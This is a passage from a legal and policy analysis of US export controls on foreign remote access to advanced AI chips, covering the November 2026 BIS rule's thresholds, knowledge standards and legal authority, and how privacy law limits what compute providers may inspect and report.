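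The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two more opinions along these lines. One, in 2011, concerned foreign technicians who look after a cloud company's servers. The other, in 2014, concerned customers who use a program online without downloading it. DeButts (2014), summarising all three opinions, points out that a provider that sent controlled software to a customer was still exporting it. Providers didn't have to police what customers did, but they were responsible for what they knew, so an American company that knowingly helped a foreign missile programme could still break the law.

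This position was reasonable in 2009, when officials worried about powerful computers leaving the country, because renting out a computer did not move it. It worked less well once many of the most valuable chips were abroad, in countries where Chinese customers could apparently rent them.

### From the 2023 chip rule to the H200 rule

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but those controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was meant to close such gaps. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send the chips to a third country "for" a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The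 22 embargoed countries, known as Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran. According to National Law Review, the text did not expressly mention renting. In the same document, BIS asked the public how to deal with customers who develop large AI models on rented computers.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with generous exceptions for close allies and limits on most other countries. A customer could have bought chips with up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H200s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, which would have made it harder for a Chinese company to bring a model it had trained abroad back to China. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply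 with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

BIS published guidance instead. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) describes a policy statement warning that suppliers might need a licence to send chips to a rental company that would use them to train AI models for Chinese companies. The statement relied on existing bans on helping foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, so it applied only where the supplier knew, or should have known, of such a use. BIS added that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for this kind of training even if the company had broken no rule. A separate list of warning signs drew exporters' attention to data centres of more than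 10 megawatts, enough to run several thousand H200s. The 800 in the Malaysian example would need only about one megawatt.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over foreign access to American chips through cloud services. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The 2026 bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

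The day after the House vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some of the same chips outright. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists three main conditions. The sale must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product, and the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, before the sale.

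In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued guidance on licences for companies headquartered in China and the other restricted countries. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that the guidance covered both the chips and servers containing them.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and officials are collecting comments until 19 January 2027. Under Executive Order 14434, official American texts now write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI", so the rule's term "advanced SI semiconductor" means an AI chip such as the H200.

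American export rules can bind a Malaysian data centre because a chip that is subject to them when it leaves the factory remains so however many times it is resold. They cover nearly all advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan, because producing these chips depends on American technology.

The main new provision, section 744.24, requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips, sends them on to another country or transfers them within one to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre that gives restricted customers more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing. It applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including in allied countries. BIS considers applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. The provision does not cover rentals used only for commercial recommender systems.

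Restricted customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The word "for" in the rule also covers some customers with no such parent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the preamble covers a customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one.

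The last category could be very broad. Suppose a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H200s to run its own language model, and one of its 5,000 business subscribers is a firm in Guangzhou. The start-up is then providing a model to a Chinese company. The rule might count only the computing that serves that subscriber, or it might count the whole cluster, and whether the data centre needs a licence depends on which. Counting only the subscriber's share would fit the rule's purpose better, because a few hundred requests a day are not a significant volume of computing. But that share would be difficult to measure, and the data centre would have to get the figures from the start-up.

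Data centre operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across connected sites. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) quotes the definition of "linked data centers", which covers sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Sites that a cloud company runs as one region would probably meet this definition, but having an internet connection at each site doesn't seem to be enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

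Chips can also come under the rule long after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand installed 2,000 H200s in 2025 for a local bank. If the bank leaves in 2027 and a Chinese company rents the chips, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, although no chip has moved. Whoever holds the chips then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Ordinary export rules can exempt a foreign product with only a small share of American parts, but data centres can't use that exemption here. Sellers must tell buyers about these duties at the time of sale, according to National Law Review.

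A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough. American agencies normally have up to 90 days to decide an application, so a data centre would have had to apply on the first day to be sure of an answer in time.

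Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk of smuggling to restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. For the five countries, the requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports each month what it shipped, to whom and in what quantity. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia with less paperwork than a Malaysian competitor, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company there.

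### What counts as knowing

The NSA's case showed how a company could comply with a ban on *knowingly* serving restricted customers by learning little about them. The November rule makes this much harder.

Export law has long defined knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided finding out. If a salesperson sees emails from a customer's "head office in Shenzhen" and decides not to ask about them, the company can't use its incomplete file to claim it didn't know.

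The definition doesn't help with a company that never collected facts that might raise suspicion. Under a note to section 744.24, which addresses this gap, chip sellers are expected to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including checks on whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know that the chips are going to a prohibited use, unless it resolves the problem before the sale.

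Suppose a Japanese operator wants to buy 500 Nvidia B200s, and a reseller with 1,500 H200s is its largest existing customer:

1. The seller asks the operator for its customer checks.
2. The operator provides ownership records for everyone except the reseller's customers, because the reseller refuses to name them.
3. The seller has no evidence that any of them is Chinese. But they could be, and 1,500 H200s come to nearly 24 million TPP, so the missing names matter.
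4. The seller must treat this as a warning sign. Unless it gets the names or some other convincing answer, it is presumed to know of a prohibited use.
5. The seller can then apply for a licence, cancel the sale, or go ahead and risk a penalty.

Before November, a seller that didn't know who was behind a reseller had little reason to find out, but now it must either find out or assume the answer is unfavourable. The suspended affiliates rule treats ownership stakes of unknown size similarly.

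The penalties are large enough to make sellers careful. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Applied Materials about $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. BIS described the fine as the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. The same penalty on 500 B200s at, say, $40,000 each would be $40 million. BIS can also require a licence for particular shipments, regardless of what the seller knows, by writing to the company or amending its regulations.

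A data centre can sometimes use its own measurements to make up for missing documents. If the Japanese reseller had only 300 H200s and the operator could show that it had no other restricted customers, the restricted total could not exceed 4.7 million TPP, even if all the reseller's users were Chinese. That is below the threshold, so the users' identities should not matter. But the note refers to the ownership of any customer, so a cautious seller might still insist on the users' names.

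The presumption works less well against customers who lie. A reseller that refuses to answer creates a warning sign, but one that supplies a complete list of invented Singaporean owners does not, unless someone checks it. The seller is two companies away from the person using the chips and relies on what the data centre has collected. Much will therefore depend on how much information officials consider "sufficient". Sellers will collect forms if officials accept them, but if officials expect company registers, bank references and site visits, sellers will have to do something closer to the full checks that Egan and Heim proposed, for customers with far fewer chips.

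The ownership records that sellers must ask about also cover more than the licence requirement does. A licence depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the note refers to any direct or indirect ownership or control. If a Singapore company had an American parent and a Chinese investor holding 10%, the records would have to show the investor, although its stake would not normally trigger a licence requirement. BIS says the wider wording is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight reads it as extending the idea of an ultimate parent to control as well as ownership. If that is right, data centres will have to judge cases in which a Chinese company appoints the directors of a customer it doesn't own.

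### The 800 chips in Malaysia

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs up to 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

The threshold for H200s is therefore 758 chips:

- 757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824, which is just under 12 million;
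- 758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656, which is just over;
- 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600, so the Singapore company's rental is covered because its ultimate parent is in China.

Customers reach the limit with far fewer of the newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s, 223 B300s, or four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks are enough. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low".

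The threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H200s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for three years does not. At 40% utilisation, those 700 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over the three years, more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The rule is easy to apply because a provider knows exactly how many chips it has rented out, but the number of chips is a poor measure of what a customer can train.

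The rule also doesn't make clear whether a data centre must count its restricted customers together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H200s each would exceed the threshold only if counted together. Until BIS clarifies this, operators would be wise to combine them, because the provision refers to what a data centre provides to restricted "companies", in the plural.

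BIS derives a second test from the 2023 rule, now in section 744.23. The preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, treats a chip as exported "for" a restricted company if that company is the data centre's only remote user, or its main one, with more than half of the total computing. This test has no minimum size. A data centre with 100 H200s would come under it if a Chinese company used 60 of them, even though those 60 chips would reach less than a tenth of the 12 million threshold.

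| What a company with a Chinese parent rents | Over 12 million TPP (section 744.24)? | Over 50% of the data centre (section 744.23)? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 H200s | Yes | Yes |
| 800 of 10,000 H200s | Yes | No |
| 700 of 10,000 H200s | No | No |
| 60 of 100 H200s | No | Yes |

The passage on the second test that Holland & Knight quotes refers to the data centre's computing capacity, so a Chinese company renting ten servers out of a thousand should be safe from that test. Steptoe thinks the test may cast doubt on renting bare-metal servers to Chinese customers at all, since such a customer is the only user of its servers. That would follow if the test applied to each server rather than to the whole data centre.

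The Malaysian operator therefore needs to know how many H200s the reseller has, how many chips are in the building and which of its sites are linked, all of which it already knows. It also needs to know that a Singapore company with a Chinese parent is using the chips, which it has to learn from the reseller. If the rental began before 19 November and the operator wants to continue it, it has until 17 February to find this out and obtain a licence.

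### Did BIS have the power to do this?

BIS gets most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exporting goods, software and technology, re-exporting them to another country or transferring them within one, and some activities of Americans abroad. A Malaysian company that rents computing to a Chinese one is not American and isn't obviously exporting anything. WilmerHale therefore thinks BIS appears to be claiming wider authority than before. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new law.

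BIS can reasonably reply that it is regulating the chips, not the service. American rules have long forbidden selling otherwise permitted goods to someone who will use them for a prohibited purpose, such as a weapons programme, and they already defined a transfer within a country to include a change in how someone uses an item. An agency's support for a bill doesn't prove that it lacks the power the bill would give it, since agencies often want Congress to settle a doubtful point.

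The reply is strongest for a company that sells new chips knowing that a Chinese customer will use them, because that is an export with a known end use. It is weaker when a data centre changes customers, though the definition of a transfer gives BIS some support. It is weakest for an existing rental that continues. Nobody ships anything and the use stays the same, so it is hard to see what the data centre would need a licence for. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. This may be why BIS warns those who miss the February deadline of "future export restrictions" and not of a fine for breaking an existing ban.

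A court may never decide the question. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its legal authority. Foreign data-centre operators that depend on new American chips also have good reasons not to sue.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government agencies also disagreed over whether to issue it.

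### Were these rentals already illegal?

BIS presents the 50% test as an explanation of the 2023 rule. If that is right, some past rentals were illegal. BIS advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Penalties for export violations can generally reach back five years, so any data centre that has served mainly Chinese customers since November 2023 could be affected. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

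The wording of the 2023 rule gives BIS some support, because it required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company as well as "to" one. If a Malaysian firm bought 1,000 H200s because a Chinese company had agreed to rent them all, it would be natural to say the firm bought them for that company.

But for three years BIS acted as if most such rentals were legal. It left its 2009 opinion in place and asked in 2023 what it should do about rented computing. In January 2024 it proposed identity checks for cloud customers under different legal powers, and in May 2025 it warned only about training that could help weapons programmes or military intelligence. That warning would have added much less if renting a whole data centre to a Chinese company had been illegal regardless of purpose. BIS also backed a bill to give it power over remote access. A company could reasonably have concluded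 from all this that renting was allowed, as lawyers did about the Indosat deal in 2025.

BIS therefore has its strongest case against companies that bought chips specifically to serve one Chinese customer, and a weak one against a data centre that gradually came to rely on Chinese customers after installing its chips. Both kinds of company now face an awkward decision about whether to report themselves, since a report usually reduces the penalty but also concedes a violation.

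### Costs and ways round

Complying will be laborious for data centres, which will have to find out who owns their customers, ask some of those customers about their own clients, and keep a running total of the computing power they rent to restricted companies across linked sites. Many existing contracts give them no right to this information, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres will have to renegotiate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has published answers to frequently asked questions and directions for reporting, but warns that the directions may change.

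The easiest way to comply is to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers far below the threshold. A data centre that loses a 50-chip customer gives up perhaps $90,000 a month at $2.50 per chip-hour, but one that fails to satisfy a supplier may get no new chips. Such caution would exclude harmless firms that the rule is meant to leave alone, much as Slack cut off people who had once visited Iran, though supporters of the rule might see the caution as a benefit.

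Section 744.24 covers exports, as well as transfers within foreign countries, so National Law Review concludes that it doesn't reach computing rented from American data centres. The Singapore company could apparently give up its 800 H200s in Malaysia, rent 800 in Virginia and train the same model. BIS can demand records more easily from an American provider than from a Malaysian one, and older restrictions on helping foreign weapons programmes still apply. But American providers have no general duty to find out who owns their customers, because the government never finished the 2024 proposal that would have required them to verify foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act could bring rentals from American data centres under the controls, since it concerns access to the chips wherever they are.

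Chinese customers could also move to suppliers that don't use American chips. This is harder outside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without a licence. Inside China, customers can rent domestic chips, or H200s if BIS has licensed their sale. A Chinese company can ask to have H200s in Shenzhen or in Malaysia, and BIS gets to examine the request first in both cases, so the January and November rules are less contradictory than they look.

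A company that doesn't want BIS to examine its request can stay under the threshold by splitting its rental between operators. If it wanted 2,100 H200s, it could rent 700 from each of three unconnected operators in large data centres, and none of them would need a licence to serve it. Splitting a rental to evade the rules is an offence under American export law, but the operators would have to compare records to notice it.

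## What does the law let providers inspect and report?

Under the November rule, a Malaysian data centre that wants new American chips has to find out who owns its customers and share the results with the chip seller. Whether a provider may lawfully inspect and share information depends on what it looks at and whom it tells. Different rules apply to reading its own records, opening a customer's files and passing either to a government.

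A provider needs no special permission to count its own chips, read its power meters or keep its invoices. But in the EU it needs a lawful reason to use data that identifies a person, which includes names and, according to a 2016 ruling by the EU's highest court, many IP addresses. Preventing fraud usually counts as a lawful reason.

The main barrier to inspecting customers' content is the contract. In its standard cloud agreement, Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content except to provide the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Promises like this bar a provider from looking out of curiosity or as a favour to an official, but they would allow inspection that a law required. Microsoft based its refusal to open the Israeli defence ministry's files on its commitments to customers. It could change those commitments for future customers, though it might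 lose some customers by doing so.

Passing information to a government is where most of the law applies.

### The Stored Communications Act

American courts have long held that people lose constitutional protection for most information they hand to a company, under what is known as the third-party doctrine. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 partly to fill that gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). *Acting Assistant Attorney General Elana Tyrangiel Testifies* divides the Act into a ban on unauthorised access, limits on what companies may disclose voluntarily, and rules for what officials can compel them to disclose.

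The Act covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, so it covers most chip rental. It probably doesn't cover a colocation landlord, who supplies only floor space and power, or a company that uses its data centre only for itself.

| What a provider discloses voluntarily | To a private company | To American officials |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's content | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions |
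| Other customer records, such as names, chip counts and probably power logs | Allowed | Banned, with exceptions |

A provider may disclose information if the customer consents, or if it must do so to run the service or protect its own property. It may also warn officials of an emergency that threatens someone's life. If it comes across content by accident and the content appears to concern a crime, it may tell the police. None of these exceptions covers a provider that merely notices a customer training a large model. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department believes companies may share aggregate figures that identify no customer. A provider could therefore tell officials how many of its large clusters were training models, without identifying the customers.

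Officials can use a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance, to get a customer's name, address, login times, IP addresses and source of payment. This is much of what an identity check collects. For more detailed records, they generally need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For content, they usually need a warrant. The Act lets officials get some cloud content with less than a warrant if they notify the customer, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that officials need a warrant for emails, and large companies now generally insist on one.

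These procedures are all meant for investigating somebody in particular, so none would produce a monthly list of every customer who rents more than a certain number of chips. Congress could add an exception for such a list, but an agency acting alone would have to rely on some other statute. BIS did this in its 2024 proposal, which used the president's emergency economic powers. That proposal never took effect, so no court had to decide whether those powers override the Act.

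The November rule largely avoids the problem because data centres give their customer records to chip sellers instead of officials. EFF's *Privacy* explains that the Act lets a provider give customer records to a private company. An independent Malaysian operator is probably outside the Act anyway. The seller isn't a cloud provider to those customers, so the Act wouldn't stop it from showing the records to BIS, which can already demand exporters' files. Officials could therefore get information that they would need a subpoena to obtain from an American cloud company.

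### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, so it doesn't apply if Amazon decides on its own to look for cryptocurrency miners. But if a law orders Amazon to look, the company acts as the government's agent, and the search has to be constitutionally reasonable. Strong government encouragement can have the same effect. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal regulations authorised railway companies to carry out but didn't require, because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and their results.

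Heim and colleagues cite laws on child sexual abuse material as a precedent for making compute providers detect and report illegal content. American law is narrower. Companies must report the material when they learn of it, but the statute expressly says they need not search for it. Courts have relied on that provision when deciding that companies that search anyway are acting as private parties.

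Congress could write a compute law the same way, requiring providers to report training they know about without making them look for it. That would avoid the Fourth Amendment problem, but it would give providers a reason not to look, as a ban on knowing violations did for the NSA.

A legal duty to inspect also raises the question of which inspections intrude on privacy. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records of their accounts, even though the law required the bank to keep them. A compute provider's records of invoices and chip-hours look very similar to those bank records. Code, training data and model weights resemble the emails and documents that the court discussed in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026.

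In *Chatrie*, police investigating a robbery obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union. The court ruled six to three that this was a search. The majority compared the location records to private documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the challenge, considers it important that the court recognised this. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that the reasoning will spread to other cloud data but notes that the older rulings on bank and phone records still stand.

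It is less clear how the law treats telemetry. Providers take these readings for their own purposes, and the readings don't track a person's movements. But in 2001 the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to measure the heat coming off a house, and in 2018 a federal appeals court found that a city was searching people's homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court let the city continue because it used the readings to run the grid and they had no link to prosecutions. Both cases depended heavily on the special status of the home, which a data centre lacks. Still, the second ruling suggests that courts would care about how often a provider took readings and what officials did with them.

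*Chatrie* is also relevant to any government demand that a provider check all its customers for signs of training, because the provider would work backwards from a pattern to customers, much as the police worked backwards from a place to suspects. The court didn't decide whether a warrant for such a search can be valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) raises the same doubt about warrants for everyone who typed a particular search term.

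### Bank reports and hotel registers

Suppose Congress required compute providers to send the Commerce Department a monthly list of customers renting more than 12 million TPP, with each customer's owners, chip count and hours. Two Supreme Court cases are especially useful for judging such a law.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash ones. A bankers' association, a bank and several depositors sued, arguing that a bank keeping records on the Treasury's orders was acting as a government agent and seizing its customers' papers. A lower court accepted the record-keeping and the reports on foreign transactions but struck down the reports on domestic ones. The Supreme Court upheld all three requirements in *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974). It reasoned that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions, so recording them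 isn't spying.

This helps the imaginary compute law, since a provider is a party to every rental. But the court did not rule on the depositors' own objection to the domestic reports, because none of them had shown that they made transactions large enough to report. Two of the six justices in the majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, without whom there would have been no majority, also warned that significantly extending the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions.

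*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) protects businesses rather than their customers. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months. As Little explains in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral person review a demand before they faced a penalty. The owners did not challenge the duty to keep a register.

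The city could have fixed the rule easily by letting officers issue a subpoena that the hotel could contest. The court listed only four industries where it had allowed inspections without such a review: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. A compute law that let officials inspect customer files on the spot would probably fail unless judges added data centres to that list.

A court may treat mandatory regular reports much like inspections on demand. In January 2019 a federal judge in New York, relying on *Patel*, blocked a city ordinance that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over monthly data on everyone who rented out a home through them. The city later settled for narrower reporting. A report on chip customers would be closer to the bank reports if it covered only a few dozen very large ones, and closer to the Airbnb ordinance if it covered everybody who rents a chip.

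The Malaysian operator could not rely on any of these cases. Foreign companies operating abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution, and BIS is making chip sales depend on the answers rather than proposing to inspect the building.

### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies, including cloud providers, to monitor the information they store or look for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still order a company to act against particular illegal content or to identify a particular customer.

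A law requiring providers to read customers' files for signs of forbidden AI work would conflict with this ban. A law requiring them to report jobs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations might not, because chip-hours aren't information that the customer stores and training a large model isn't illegal. A duty to search all telemetry for *undeclared* training would be more likely to conflict with the ban, since its purpose would be to find lawbreakers. Identity checks seem to be allowed, because the same Act requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses, identity documents and bank details.

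The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what compute providers can do with content that contains personal data, such as a hospital's scans. The hospital decides how to use the scans, so the provider is a "processor" that may handle them only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. A duty under American law would not be enough. Providers don't need a customer's instructions to handle their own account records, because they decide what to collect and why.

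The AI Act imposes few duties on compute providers. In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model. That company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or of learning that it will. A cloud company that rents out the chips has no matching duty, and the Act gives the Commission no express power to demand the cloud company's usage records to check the developer's figure. In April 2025, the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act. Its stated aims were to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure European cloud services for critical uses, neither of which requires anyone to vet customers.

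### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer suspected of involvement in drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland.

Microsoft had stored the emails in Ireland because of the country the customer gave when signing up, which nobody had checked. A suspect in New York could therefore have had their emails stored abroad by giving a foreign country. An appeals court still sided with Microsoft in 2016, ruling that Congress had not meant the Stored Communications Act to apply overseas.

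Other companies, including Google, then made the same argument. In *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (2017), Google and the account holders were in the United States, but some of the data was on foreign servers. Google could move the data whenever it liked for its own business reasons. American officials complained that Google could not reliably say which country a given email was in, so they did not know which country to ask for help. The judge ordered Google to produce the data.

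The Department of Justice's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation Petition* asked the Supreme Court whether a company had to disclose emails under its control even if it stored them abroad. In March 2018, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires cloud and communications companies to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is located (U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018)). The government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot in April.

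Under the CLOUD Act, an American warrant covers files that a customer keeps in Amazon's Malaysian data centres, but ordinarily not files held by an independent Malaysian operator with no American presence. Officials still need a warrant, order or subpoena to see the files. Willkie's *US Electronic Communications Privacy Act* notes that companies can object if obeying would break the law of the country where the data is. Congress created a specific procedure for such objections, but only for countries with a CLOUD Act agreement, such as Britain and Australia. In other cases the company has to ask the judge to weigh the two countries' interests.

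Under the EU's GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is not in itself a valid reason to send personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it. European data protection authorities advised in 2019 that a CLOUD Act warrant would therefore rarely be enough. An executive at Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data, though he said they had not done so. The EU has also adopted the American principle. Since August 2026, prosecutors in one member state have been able to order a cloud company in another to produce evidence, wherever the data is stored.

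### When the chip seller asks for the customer list

The November rule creates a different conflict because the request comes from a supplier. A Frankfurt data centre that wants 500 B200s receives a questionnaire rather than a court order that a judge could review. It may refuse, but the seller is then presumed to know of a prohibited use and will probably not deliver.

The data centre can lawfully give most of the answers. The GDPR protects people, so it generally doesn't cover the names of corporate customers and their parent companies, but it does cover the names of individual owners and directors. The data centre can't justify sending those names by citing a duty under American law, because only European legal duties count. It would have to show that its interest in buying chips outweighs the owners' interest in privacy. It would also need an approved way of sending the data to the United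 States, such as the 2023 agreement under which American companies can certify that they follow certain privacy rules.

Confidentiality clauses may be a bigger obstacle. A customer whose contract keeps its rental secret can sue the data centre for revealing it. Standard contracts usually excuse disclosure under a "binding order", but a seller's questionnaire isn't one. In Malaysia, the data protection law also covers only individuals, and companies can mostly comply by telling them who will receive their details and getting their consent. So both data centres could solve much of the problem with better contracts, at least for new customers.

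Jones Day reads the rule as requiring suppliers to ask whether a data centre's customers are restricted entities. A data centre could try to answer without naming its customers, by providing either an auditor's statement that none are restricted entities or a list of each customer's chip count and the location of its parent's headquarters. This would protect customers well, but sellers would find it harder to check, and BIS may not consider it "sufficient information".

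Governments might forbid their data centres to answer, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. China has less to lose from such measures, and its Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese parent company could cite this law when declining to explain who owns it.

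### Is oversight of computing a threat to privacy?

Supporters of oversight argue that it can be much less intrusive than the surveillance people usually worry about. Egan and Heim say that monitoring large users doesn't require privacy trade-offs, because compute providers already know how much each customer uses. Heim and colleagues would also rely on non-confidential information. For example, a report that a company rented 20,000 chips in March would not reveal anyone's health, friends or opinions.

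The claim that there is no trade-off goes too far. A bank knows its customers' balances, but customers would still care if it began sending that information to the government. The Stored Communications Act rightly treats giving records to the government as separate from holding them, because officials can use records a provider keeps for billing to open an investigation.

Critics also have grounds to doubt that thresholds will stay high. The $10,000 threshold for American cash reports dates from the early 1970s, when it was worth over $70,000 in 2023 money. Nobody has raised it, and financial institutions filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Fixed chip thresholds could also cover more customers over time as chips improve. The November rule's limit, now 223 B300s, would be 23 of a future chip ten times as powerful. The rule's ownership checks already cover customers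 of every size.

For AI companies, the greater danger is the loss of trade secrets. Chip counts and hours show when a developer started a training run, how large it is and roughly when it will end, which is valuable information to a competitor. Nvidia sells to many competing data centres, so the questionnaires could give it most of their customer lists. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to leak trade secrets, but that doesn't protect against theft. In 2024, Chinese hackers reportedly broke into systems that American telephone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, and a register of everyone training large models would be a similar target.

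The two sides disagree less about the largest rentals than it may seem. A yearly or monthly chip count for a company spending millions is a modest intrusion, and encryption, short retention periods and a ban on using the data for anything else would reduce the risks. The critics' objections are much stronger for second-by-second power readings, small customers and anything that involves opening files.

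### Which methods would need new laws

| Method | Can a provider do it voluntarily? | What would it take to make it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying where chips are | Yes | A new duty on chipmakers, such as the Chip Security Act |
| Checking login addresses | Yes, with a lawful reason in the EU | New rules, though American sanctions law already punishes firms that ignore what they have |
| Checking customers' identity and owners | Yes, by asking | For foreign customers of American providers, a final version of BIS's 2024 rule; for American customers, probably a new statute; in the EU, new legislation |
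| Classifying workloads from telemetry | Usually, if the contract allows it | New legislation, which would have to survive the Fourth Amendment or the EU's ban on general monitoring |
| Regularly reporting named customers to officials | Not to American officials, without consent or another exception | New legislation in both the United States and the EU |
| Comparing customer lists with other providers | Risky under competition law | Official guidance or an exemption |
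| Reading customers' code and data | Only as far as the contract allows | New legislation, and in the United States probably a warrant each time |
| Proofs from confidential computing | Yes, if the customer cooperates | New legislation or a licence condition |

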